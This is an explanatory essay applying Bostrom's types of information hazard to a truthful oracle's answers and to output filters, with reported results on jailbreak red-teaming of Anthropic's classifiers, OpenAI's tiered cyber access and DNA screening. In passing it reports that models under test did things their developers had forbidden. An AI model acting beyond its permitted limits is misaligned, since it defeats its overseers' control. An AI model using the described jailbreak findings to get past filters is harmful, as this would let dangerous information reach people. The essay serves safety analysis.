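# Types of information hazard in the answers of a superintelligent oracle

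## What is an information hazard, and how would an oracle's answer be sorted?

An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread of true information. If a burglar learns where a family keeps its money and when it will be home, the family is in more danger even though what he learned is true. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) and sorted such risks by how the information reaches people and by the kind of harm that follows.

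His paper catalogues these harms without trying to estimate how common or serious they are, or to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. He wrote that anyone who wants to draw policy conclusions would have to do both. Calling something an information hazard therefore does not by itself mean that anyone should keep it secret.

Researchers call an AI that only answers questions an oracle. Even if an oracle far more capable than people always answered truthfully, its answers could still do harm. The obvious safeguard is a filter, a person or program that reads each answer before release. How much a filter can catch depends on whether the harm lies in a number, a general idea, the wording, or perhaps nowhere in the text at all. The first division in Bostrom's catalogue can be used to identify where the harm lies.

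### The definition and what it leaves out

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the definition includes information that might spread, an answer that a filter has blocked remains a hazard for as long as someone stores a copy. If the filter is a person, the information has already reached that person. Information can also be a hazard without anyone using it to cause harm, because it may upset the person who reads it or break up an arrangement that depended on nobody knowing it.

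Bostrom does not count rightful harm as an information hazard. Police who learn where a criminal is hiding will harm him by arresting him, and that can be a good thing, though Bostrom allows that the information is a hazard from the criminal's point of view. Because a hazard depends on point of view, whoever runs a filter has to decide whose losses count.

Bostrom considers only true information. He leaves out false information, such as a mistaken report that a carcinogenic drug is safe, because the ways it does harm are mostly obvious, even though it can kill people. He also leaves out harm done by commands. A dictator who orders an invasion spreads information in a trivial sense, but the harm comes from the order.

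Leaving out falsehoods excludes none of a truthful oracle's answers. Commands need a little more care, because an answer can function as one. If a ministry had a standing rule to carry out whatever the oracle recommended, a recommendation would do harm in the way an order does, and the remedy would be to change the rule. Program code that a computer runs as soon as the oracle has written it would do harm in much the same way. Such harm bears on what people should connect an oracle to rather than on what they should let it tell them.

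### Six transfer modes

A transfer mode is a way in which information reaches a receiver. Bostrom distinguishes six and attaches a hazard to each.

A *data hazard* is a risk from specific details. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. The recipient can use such details with little or no change, and could otherwise get them only through long work, if at all.

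An *idea hazard* is a risk from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, since he can work out the rest. Bostrom points out that even just showing that a nuclear bomb is possible can make it more likely that somebody else will try to build one and succeed. The danger of an idea depends heavily on who hears it, since the idea of fission is useless to an untrained reader but might once have saved a national weapons programme a lot of time.

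An *attention hazard* is a risk from pointing to a potent idea or fact, even one that is already public. Bostrom argues that an adversary has to search countless ways of doing harm for the one that would serve him best, and anyone who points to a few good ones shortens that search. If experts mostly discuss defence against viral attack, an adversary may infer that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives. The better the experts are at identifying the worst weaknesses, the more he gains from listening to them. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention to information. *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright's memoir of his work in British intelligence, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it, although Bostrom considers it rather dull.

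A *template hazard* is a risk from presenting something that others can imitate. A competitor may copy a firm's processes or how it organises its work, even if nobody at the firm wrote these down. Bostrom also counts a bad role model as a template hazard, because people shape their characters by emulating others, often without noticing.

A *signalling hazard* is a risk from what a statement, or the fact that someone made it, reveals about its sender. In Bostrom's example, some academic subjects attract crackpots, and a serious scholar who works on one of them may look like a crackpot too, even if nothing he writes about it is dangerous. Society also loses if its ablest researchers avoid the subject, or if they use heavy formalism and expensive apparatus because crackpots find those hard to copy.

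An *evocation hazard* is a risk from how someone words or presents content. A vivid account of an event can set off psychological processes that a dry account of the same event would not.

### The second division, by effect

Bostrom then sorts hazards again, by the harm that follows. His groups, with the types that he puts in each, are these:

| Group | Types of hazard |
|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | Competitiveness (including enemy, intellectual property and commitment hazards); knowing too much |
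| Risks to social organisation and markets | Norm (including information asymmetry, unveiling and recognition hazards) |
| Risks of irrationality and error | Ideological; distraction and temptation; role model; biasing; de-biasing; neuropsychological; information-burying |
| Risks to valuable states and activities | Psychological reaction (including disappointment, spoiler and mindset hazards); belief-constituted value; embarrassment, which Bostrom marks as mixed |
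| Risks from information technology systems | Information system (including infrastructure failure, infrastructure misuse and artificial intelligence hazards) |
| Risks from development | Development |

An information hazard can be classified by both its effect and its mode of transfer. Bostrom imagines a recovering alcoholic who reads a vivid description of a wine, the 1990 Château Pétrus. The effect is temptation and the mode is evocation. An enemy hazard can arise through almost any mode. When a country invents a weapon, its rivals may get the blueprints from a spy, pick up only the idea, learn which line of research deserves attention, or copy how the laboratory worked.

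Harm to social organisation is harder to picture because it doesn't require an enemy. In Bostrom's example, hundreds of drivers on their way to the Glastonbury music festival reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver dimly remembers the route, with a 2/3 chance of being correct. The first two both turn right. The third remembers the way as left, but he has seen two drivers turn right. If all their memories are equally reliable, the odds are 2 to 1 that right is correct, so he turns right too, and every driver behind him reasons the same way. There is a 1/9 chance that the first two drivers both remember wrongly, in which case everybody gets lost and there is no festival. In thick fog, where no driver could see the car in front, about two-thirds would almost certainly have arrived, and the sound of the music would have guided the rest. Seeing the other cars gave each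 driver true and relevant information but made the group more likely to fail.

Sorting an oracle's answers by mode is more practical than sorting them by effect. A filter can examine the answer, but the effect has not happened yet and will depend on who reads the answer and what is happening in the world at the time.

### A narrower use of the term

People who work on language models often use "information hazard" in a narrower sense. Weidinger and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, used it as the heading for cases where a model leaks private or sensitive facts, or infers them correctly. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a collection of test questions that a responsible model should decline, kept the heading and roughly the same contents. Both works put help with crime under a separate heading, malicious uses. AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry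 consortium MLCommons described in a 2025 paper, has categories for privacy and indiscriminate weapons but no category called information hazards.

A reader from that literature could easily misread Bostrom. In his terms, a leaked medical record and a weapon blueprint (his standard example) are both data hazards, but only the medical record would count as an information hazard under the narrower usage. The broad sense is the right one for an oracle, since there is no reason to expect that the most harmful thing in its answers would be someone's private details.

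### The oracle and the filter

An oracle only answers questions. It doesn't send unprompted messages or run programs on other machines, so it affects the world only through what people do after reading its answers.

Two further assumptions make the case hard. The oracle is far more capable than people, so some of its answers will be ones that nobody else could have found and few can check. It is also truthful, meaning that every statement in its answers is true and that it does not mislead the reader by selecting which true statements to include. A truthful oracle can still leave things out or reply that it does not know.

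Truthfulness in this sense does not ensure that readers act well on what they learn. Bostrom imagines a man called Bob who is committed to doing whatever a certain scripture commands. Bob has not come across the passage that commands readers to drink sea water. If someone tells him about it, he learns something true about the scripture and then drinks sea water. The harm comes from a true statement combined with a bad belief that Bob already held. An honest oracle could harm many people in the same way without intending to mislead them.

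Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that deceive people or pursue aims of their own. Assuming that the oracle is truthful sets those dangers aside, so any remaining harm comes from the information and what people do with it.

The filter passes, edits or blocks each answer. It has access to the question and the answer, and may also have access to the asker's identity. It usually can't determine who will eventually read the answer, because readers can share it. The filter can fail by letting a hazard through or by blocking a harmless answer, which is a false positive. Blocking every answer would catch every hazard in the text, but it would also make the oracle useless.

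### How near present systems come

No existing system fits this description, but in mathematics a person has already been able to pose a question to a model and get, some hours later, a written answer that no human had found. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as a user of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, could use in three hours. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt, which told the model to resolve the problem even if it was an open one. One claimed result would lower the exponent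 that measures how the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size, from about 2.37 to 2.25.

The answers are less reliable than an oracle's would be. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others a day after the release. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat the claim that one agent solved such problems from one prompt as unverified until others can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Present models also do more than answer questions. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* reports that since July several companies, including OpenAI, have described models under test doing things their developers had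 not planned or had forbidden.

In October, OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts it judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The company also consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, about how to release them. According to Engadget, the panel's guidelines called for prompt publication through academic channels and for details such as the prompts and the computing costs. OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the computing time for particular problems. The selection and the guidelines concern scholarly value and the ability of others to check the work. The press accounts mention no check for harmful uses. OpenAI may have made one without announcing it, and most pure mathematics would presumably pass.

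The company has been stricter with a later result, again out of concern for correctness. It is withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, a framework in physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the committee first wants to be convinced that the proof is right. A truthful oracle's answers would not need this check for errors.

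Companies have taken more care with cryptography, the part of mathematics where a correct answer could do plain harm. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break encryption. This restricts which questions staff ask the AI, but doesn't filter its answers. Anthropic came closer to filtering answers. On 30 November 2026 it published four papers, based on work by unreleased models, on the lattice cryptography behind new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Outside cryptographers and the US government had received drafts beforehand, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). One paper contained a quantum algorithm that outpaces known methods only at key sizes far beyond those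 in use, and Anthropic said it had tried and failed to extend the result into a practical threat. In this case people examined an AI's findings for danger before the public saw them, with the advantage that human experts could still follow the argument.

### A lock maker's question, sorted six ways

A hypothetical example shows how an oracle's answer would be sorted. A lock maker asks an oracle which fault in its best-selling lock a thief could exploit most easily, and how to fix it. The maker is asking in good faith and needs the answer. The oracle writes a two-page answer.

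The answer includes the dimensions of a tool that opens the lock, a strip of spring steel of a certain thickness with its tip bent at a certain angle. This description is a data hazard because anyone with a vice and a file could make the tool from it.

The answer also contains an idea hazard, because it explains the principle of the fault. The latch and the bolt share one spring, so pressure on the latch also frees the bolt. A locksmith who read only that sentence could design his own tool and look for the same arrangement in other makes of lock.

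The oracle's ranking is an attention hazard because it can help a thief even if every weakness it lists is already public. The oracle has compared 1,000 weaknesses in the lock and put the shared spring first. Suppose all 1,000 had already appeared in trade journals, so that a diligent thief could have collected the whole list. He would have needed about 500 attempts on average to reach the best one by trying them in random order, but the ranking lets him start with it.

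The maker will want to examine next year's model too, so the oracle explains its method, which is to list every part that moves when the key turns and work out what else could move each one. This is a template hazard because the method works just as well on a competitor's locks or a bank's.

To persuade the maker's directors to pay for a recall, the oracle describes a burglary in which a child is awake on the landing and the door handle slowly turns. Some readers will sleep badly, and others might find it exciting. The description is an evocation hazard because a plain statement that burglars could enter while people are at home would convey the same fact, probably without either effect.

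The signalling hazard is the hardest to identify. Anyone who learns of the answer has evidence that this maker's locks are weak, even models the answer doesn't mention, and may infer that the maker had its own doubts. Bostrom ties signalling to the sender, which is the oracle when the answer first goes out. But the maker also becomes a sender when it forwards the answer to its dealers or announces a repair, and the dealers will then wonder about the maker's workmanship. The oracle also reveals that it can find faults of this kind on request.

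One workable way to sort an answer is to change one thing about it and see whether the risk falls.

| Hazard | Change that should lower the risk |
|---|---|
| Data | Delete the dimensions and keep the explanation |
| Idea | Delete the explanation of the shared spring |
| Attention | List the 1,000 weaknesses in alphabetical order |
| Template | Give the fault without the method that found it |
| Evocation | Put the same facts in dry prose |
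| Signalling | Remove every trace of who asked and who answered |

The types overlap, as the table shows. The line "first of 1,000: the shared spring" carries both an idea hazard and an attention hazard, and reordering the list would remove only the attention hazard. A method written out with exact tolerances is both data and a template. Data and ideas differ in degree, since "shared spring" is a vague hint to a layman but close to a set of instructions for a locksmith. Bostrom does not present his modes as exclusive, and it matters little whether each sentence gets exactly one label. The overlap matters for a filter because deleting a sentence to remove one hazard may leave another hazard in place.

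### Three tests for a filter

Bostrom did not devise his types with filters in mind. The yardstick for filters is therefore this reference's own, and it consists of three tests. A filter can catch a hazard only if:

1. the hazard lies in the text of the answer;
2. the filter can recognise the hazard without knowing the reader;
3. the filter can remove the hazard and leave the answer useful.

A filter can find the tool's dimensions in the text, but not the fact that the lock maker asked. News of a text can also cause alarm among people who have not read it, as happened with Anthropic's cryptography papers. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes about ten days of rumour before the papers came out, including a story in *Nature* on 26 November that speculated about a devastating breakthrough. Many of the rumours concerned RSA, an older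 and very widely used form of encryption, which the papers do not threaten. The reviewers could not have calmed anyone by rewriting the drafts, because the alarmed people had not read them. Much of what those people feared was false, so the episode is only partly an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. The true part, which was enough to start the rumours, was that an AI company had found something about cryptography.

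Without information about the reader, a filter can easily recognise a hazard that almost anyone could misuse, but not one that only a few people could. The sentence about the shared spring means nothing to most people. Its danger depends on whether a skilled locksmith with bad intentions will see it, which a filter usually can't determine. A filter set for the worst reader will flag many harmless texts, while one set for the average reader will let this sentence through.

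The usefulness of a filtered answer depends on what the asker wanted, and the lock maker wanted to fix the fault. If the filter removes the tool, the principle and the burglary, only the repair is left, which is to fit a separate spring to the bolt. A competent reader can quickly work out the fault from that instruction. If the filter removes the repair too, the maker gets an empty answer and keeps selling the faulty lock.

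These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A filter that can't interpret an answer may miss a hazard even if the hazard is in the text, dangerous in anyone's hands and easy to cut. This is unlikely in the lock example but could be normal with an oracle. Mathematicians already struggle to review several hundred machine-written papers at once, even though those papers answer questions that people had posed and partly understood.

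## Can a filter catch specific dangerous data?

Of the six hazards in the lock maker's answer, the tool's dimensions are the easiest for a filter to find, because they are a few figures with units attached and are dangerous no matter who asked for them. People who propose filters for AI often have hazards of this kind in mind. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 ways of reducing these risks. Their two examples of dangerous outputs, code that looks like malware and viral genome sequences, are both data in Bostrom's sense. Between 51% and 84% of the experts, depending on the area of risk, agreed that filtering inputs and outputs would help. The survey collected opinions, but developers have since published measurements.

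Specific data are easier to filter partly because they are long and exact. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^100, or about 10^60, possible strings of 100 letters. If an answer contains 100 letters in a row from the genome of a listed pathogen, chance can't explain the match. The match doesn't prove danger, since harmless relatives of a pathogen may share long stretches of its genome, but a reviewer will know exactly where to look. A general idea is much harder to match because a writer can word it in countless ways.

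A data hazard easily meets the first of the three tests for a filter, because the danger is in the text itself. It usually meets the second as well. Detailed instructions for a nerve agent are so dangerous in a few people's hands that a filter can block them for everyone, though whether a reader without practical skill could use them is a separate question. The third test is harder to meet, because some readers need the data. The directors who must approve the lock maker's recall lose nothing if the filter cuts the thickness of the spring steel, but the engineer who has to check that the repaired lock resists the tool needs that figure.

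### How an output classifier is built

The simplest filter compares an answer with a list of forbidden data, so it catches only data that is on the list or close to it. Developers of language models therefore use classifiers, programs trained on examples to tell one kind of text from another. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them.

The developers start by listing categories of permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. The permitted categories limit how often the classifier blocks harmless text that resembles forbidden text.

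The developers then need a large number of labelled examples. They use a language model that has not been trained to refuse requests to write questions in every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The developers translate and paraphrase the examples to produce more, keeping the same labels, and add harmless text collected from contractors.

A second language model learns from these examples to give a score after each token (a word or part of a word). The score is its estimate of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Training penalises scores that are far from the label. If the score is p, the penalty is −ln p for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. For a harmful answer, the penalty is therefore 0.01 if the score is 0.99 and 4.6 if the score is 0.01. The total is the sum of these penalties over all tokens,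 plus a term that keeps the model good at predicting the next word.

Scoring every token lets the system stop an answer halfway, but the user has already seen the words before that point. Sharma and colleagues therefore change the score gradually during training, from each position's own score to the highest score so far, so that one high score anywhere is enough to flag the answer.

The last step is to choose a threshold above which the system stops the answer. Suppose a filter gives 0.97 to the paragraph with the dimensions of the lock tool, 0.60 to a paragraph with the measurements of the replacement spring, and 0.02 to the address of a supplier. The maker gets the spring measurements if the threshold is 0.9, but not if it is 0.5, and without them it can't order the part. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most attacks while keeping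 false positives below fixed ceilings, such as half a percentage point of extra refusals on one collection of real conversations. Training can't determine where to set such a ceiling, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Measured performance

Sharma and colleagues tested two main versions of their system. The first was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a model to reveal information its developers want withheld. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on nearly every question in a field. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found one that got the prototype to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic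 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it useless as a product.

The second version covered only chemical weapons and was practical to run. With classifiers, the model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds that the developers had kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without them. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to answer rose by 23.7%. These attacks were automated, so neither version was shown to combine the impressive result against people with the tolerable false positive rate. When the team used the improved method for the full range of weapons, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic was higher, at about 1.74%.

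A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a successor, also from Anthropic, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first changed the classifier to read the answer together with the question, since some answers look harmless on their own. This "exchange classifier" was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce compute, they added a lighter check that screens every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

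In the final system, the first check is a linear probe. As a language model writes, it computes a long series of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds very little computation. For one openly available model, the team estimated that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe's score is high enough, the separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

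Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by counting serious failures. They classed a failure as serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
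| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest gain. The team also presents the drop in refusal rate, from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported to 0.05%, as a large improvement. But the team itself measured a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation, so the like-for-like improvement is small. Both intermediate systems also refused less often than the final one.

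The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on it over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious failure. If it failed as often as the system in the row above, and the attempts were independent, they would have found 1.7 serious failures on average, and one or none almost half the time. Even at the last generation's failure rate, they would have found one or none about one time in nine. None of the attacks on the final system was universal at this level of detail, but a universal attack may still exist. The paid attackers had also found no universal attack on the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the programme later found one with a lot of effort and automated tools.

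These are good results for a filter, even on a cautious reading. They make it hard to doubt that a filter can block most attempts to extract weapons data without annoying a large share of ordinary users, though that doubt was reasonable a few years ago. But every figure comes from questions whose dangerous answers the testers already knew. The testers graded each response by checking it for particular facts that a harmful answer would contain, and nobody could write such a checklist for an answer that no human understands.

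### When hazardous answers are rare

When hazardous answers are rare, almost everything a filter blocks can be harmless, even if the filter rarely makes mistakes. Suppose an oracle gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 100 are hazardous, and the filter catches 99% of the hazardous answers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 hazardous answers, but also 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,098 blocked answers is hazardous.

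This happens because harmless answers are far more common than hazardous ones. If 10,000 of the million answers were hazardous, the same filter would stop 9,900 of them and 9,900 harmless ones, so half of its alarms would be right. When only 100 in a million answers are hazardous, the false positive rate matters far more to the oracle's users than raising the detection rate by another fraction of a percent.

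| False positive rate | Hazardous answers stopped | Harmless answers stopped | Share of stopped answers that are hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.38% | 99 | 3,800 | 2.5% |
| 0.05% | 99 | 500 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

The two Anthropic papers report the second and third rates for ordinary traffic. These rates are only a rough guide here, because the 0.05% includes any justified refusals, and nobody has measured a 99% detection rate for either system on real hazards.

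Whether 9,999 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The filter stops 101 harmless answers for each hazardous one. Blocking everything it flags is worthwhile if releasing a hazardous answer is on average more than 101 times as bad as withholding a harmless one. This is doubtful for answers about picking a lock, but almost certainly true for answers about a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. A filter for pathogen data can therefore be worth having even if 99 of every 100 answers it flags are harmless.

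However, false alarms affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so an average over all traffic understates the problem for people who ask them. A chemist may run into the filter every day, and chemists are among the people who could do the most good with an oracle's answers about chemistry.

The obvious remedy is to have people check the flagged answers. At ten minutes each, 10,098 answers would take one reviewer about 1,700 hours, or 42 working weeks, which a large company could easily afford. A second automatic filter would be cheaper. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, a system that blocked only answers flagged by both would block about 98 hazardous and 100 harmless ones. But two classifiers trained on the same examples tend to make the same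 mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, a probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which is one reason they combined a probe with a separate classifier.

### Separate access for trusted readers

The lock maker's engineer needs the tool's dimensions and the public doesn't. A filter that works on the text alone has to treat them alike, but a developer that knows who is asking can give them different answers. OpenAI has done this with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rates "Critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model has this rating because, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra is not an oracle, because it can also act on computers,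 but it raises the same problem of who may read a detailed answer.

The public version of OpenAI's Astra model will review code for security and write patches, but it won't write a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a flaw can be used for an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A patch and an exploit can be equally specific, and both can concern the same few lines of code. OpenAI therefore distinguishes between them by their use.

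OpenAI first opened Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme for cyber defence, and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and developers within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its most advanced cyber abilities are being released more slowly, first to a small group of testers and then to members of the Daybreak Blue tier. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk than from others, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

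Figures for an earlier group of models show how much difference such tiers can make. OpenAI tested three versions on requests for advanced cyber work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them. Daybreak Blue members, who get the same model without the separate cyber filters, would have received answers to 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for members of the stricter Daybreak Red tier, answered 95%.

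Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself had learned to refuse them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* gives this as the reason for training a separate model for trusted defenders. The filters could still be useful, since they might have stopped the same requests if the model had not, and they may matter more when someone is trying to trick the model. OpenAI reports that Astra itself refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

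Tiers help with the second test for a filter, since the system no longer has to judge a text without knowing the reader. But the readers themselves must then be judged, and a trusted person can pass an answer on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists compromised accounts and use outside the approved purpose among the risks within trusted groups. OpenAI also assesses the danger of a whole operation rather than of single answers, because steps that are each permissible can add up to something harmful. In such a case, a filter that examines answers one at a time fails the first test because no single answer contains the hazard.

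Safeguards can also hinder honest users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might block legitimate work, including some not directly related to cybersecurity.

### Data that are on no list

We have assumed so far that somebody knows what the dangerous data look like, but an oracle far more capable than people could produce data that nobody has seen before. Astra already does this in a small way. OpenAI tested it on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During the test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported, so a list of known flaws would not have included them.

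OpenAI could nevertheless identify what Astra had produced, because software is easy to test. Its experts had Astra attack a widely used browser in a laboratory. OpenAI reports that after 29 hours Astra had an exploit that worked on a version lacking some of the usual protections, and that it needed 12 more hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. A reviewer can check whether an exploit takes control of a machine by running it on an isolated computer, without understanding every step. The company then told the makers of the software and withheld the product names and the details of the exploits.

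Biological data is harder to check. To find out what a new protein does, a reviewer has to make it, which may itself be dangerous. Predicting its effects from the sequence is safer but unreliable. OpenAI gave Astra 5,000 variants of the shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, with a measurement of how well each one packaged its genetic cargo. Astra then predicted the results for 1,100 other variants. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.528, below the 0.600 that OpenAI provisionally treats as a warning sign. In a similar test on mutations of the human protein SHP2, it scored 0.40, also below the warning level of 0.60.

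These low scores are good news for OpenAI, since a model that can't predict what a sequence will do is less likely to design a dangerous one. But they also mean that a program with Astra's ability could not reliably judge a new sequence from an oracle that was much better at biology. The general difficulty is the gap in ability between the system that writes an answer and whoever examines it. If both improve together, the filter may keep up, but the gap is widest when a human reviews the answers of a superintelligent oracle.

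Screening DNA orders is the closest thing to a real test of this. Companies that make DNA to order compare each sequence with lists of dangerous ones before they ship it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues tested whether the screening software could detect proteins of concern that AI design programs had altered. At first it could not do so reliably. After its makers updated it, the software detected an average of about 97% of the altered proteins that were most likely to still work.

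That is encouraging because it shows that screeners can adapt to recognise data that are on no list, but there are two reasons not to expect the same success with an oracle. The researchers knew which proteins the AI programs had started from, so they could tell which sequences the software should have caught and improve it. An oracle might design a harmful protein that resembles no known one, and then neither the software nor the people who maintain it would have anything to compare it with. The team also used computer predictions to judge which proteins would still work, so the 97% depends partly on the kind of prediction that becomes unreliable for unfamiliar sequences.

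A stricter filter could pass only data that a reviewer recognises as harmless. This would stop new hazards without anyone having to identify them. But suppose a hospital asks the oracle for a protein that dissolves blood clots, and the oracle replies with a sequence of 300 amino acids that nobody has seen before. The filter would have to block the sequence, as it would a new toxin, because no reviewer could recognise it as harmless. Much of what people would want from an oracle is new data, so this filter fails the third test on the answers that make the oracle most valuable.

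A better idea is for the reviewer to ask the oracle, which is truthful by assumption, what the sequence does and whether anyone could use it to kill people. This would probably catch many hazards that no list contains, but someone still has to choose the question. If the reviewer asks whether something could possibly be misused, a truthful oracle will answer yes for kitchen knives and most medicines. If the reviewer asks how many deaths to expect from releasing the answer, the oracle may need information about who will read it, which takes the reviewer back to the second test. The method also fails completely if the oracle is less truthful than its builders think, and a filter is usually meant to work even when the system it guards can't be trusted.

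The probes of Cunningham and colleagues can use the system's knowledge without asking it anything. A probe works on the numbers inside the model writing the answer, so it could in principle detect that the model has represented a sequence as toxic even if no human would recognise the toxin. In tests on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe alone. But a probe has to be trained on examples labelled by people or weaker models. Whether a probe trained on familiar toxins would detect a kind that nobody had imagined is an open question, and probably the most important one for filtering an oracle's data.

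### Removing the data before training

A developer could try to prevent a system from learning dangerous data instead of filtering them out of its answers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on language models whose weights anyone can download, where filters around the model are little use because whoever runs it can leave them off. The researchers removed texts about dangerous biology before training began. The resulting models could answer few questions about the removed subject and were hard to teach it afterwards, but showed no visible loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They could still use such information when it was supplied with the question.

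Removing dangerous texts from an oracle's training data avoids the need to judge each answer or review alarms, but information can survive the removal of every text that states it. Treutlein and colleagues demonstrated this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) with a harmless example. They trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. Three distances from known places are normally enough to fix a point on a map, so the city's identity was implicit in the data. The models of 2024 were unreliable at this, especially when they were small or the problems were harder.

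Later models are far better at combining information. In a test on older security flaws, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled another from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI therefore warns that memory may have inflated Astra's perfect score. Removing published accounts of old flaws from the training data might have prevented this recall, but it would not have stopped Astra from finding the two unreported flaws in V8, because there were no published accounts of them to remove.

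A superintelligent oracle could presumably derive much more, but not everything. If a shopkeeper sets the six-digit code of his safe at random, an oracle that has never seen the code has only a one in a million chance of guessing it on the first try, however intelligent it is. But it could work out the dimensions of a tool that opens his front door if it knew how the lock was built. Dangerous biological data lie somewhere between the two. The exact genome of a particular virus is largely an accident of evolution that nobody could deduce from chemistry, but an oracle might design a different sequence that does the same harm.

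Removal therefore works best for data that depend on chance, such as passwords, private records and the exact sequences of existing organisms. To protect data that can be deduced from general knowledge, a developer would have to remove that knowledge too. In the lock maker's case, that means removing the drawings of the lock, but without them the oracle could not tell the maker how to repair the lock.

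## Can a filter catch a dangerous general idea?

An idea hazard differs from a data hazard in that a prepared reader can supply the missing details himself. For example, a locksmith who knows that a lock's latch and bolt share one spring doesn't need the dimensions of the tool that opens it, though they would save him an afternoon. He can buy the lock, measure the gap and cut strips of steel until one fits.

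One example in Bostrom's paper describes in 17 words a way to breed antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and a microbiologist may need no more than that.

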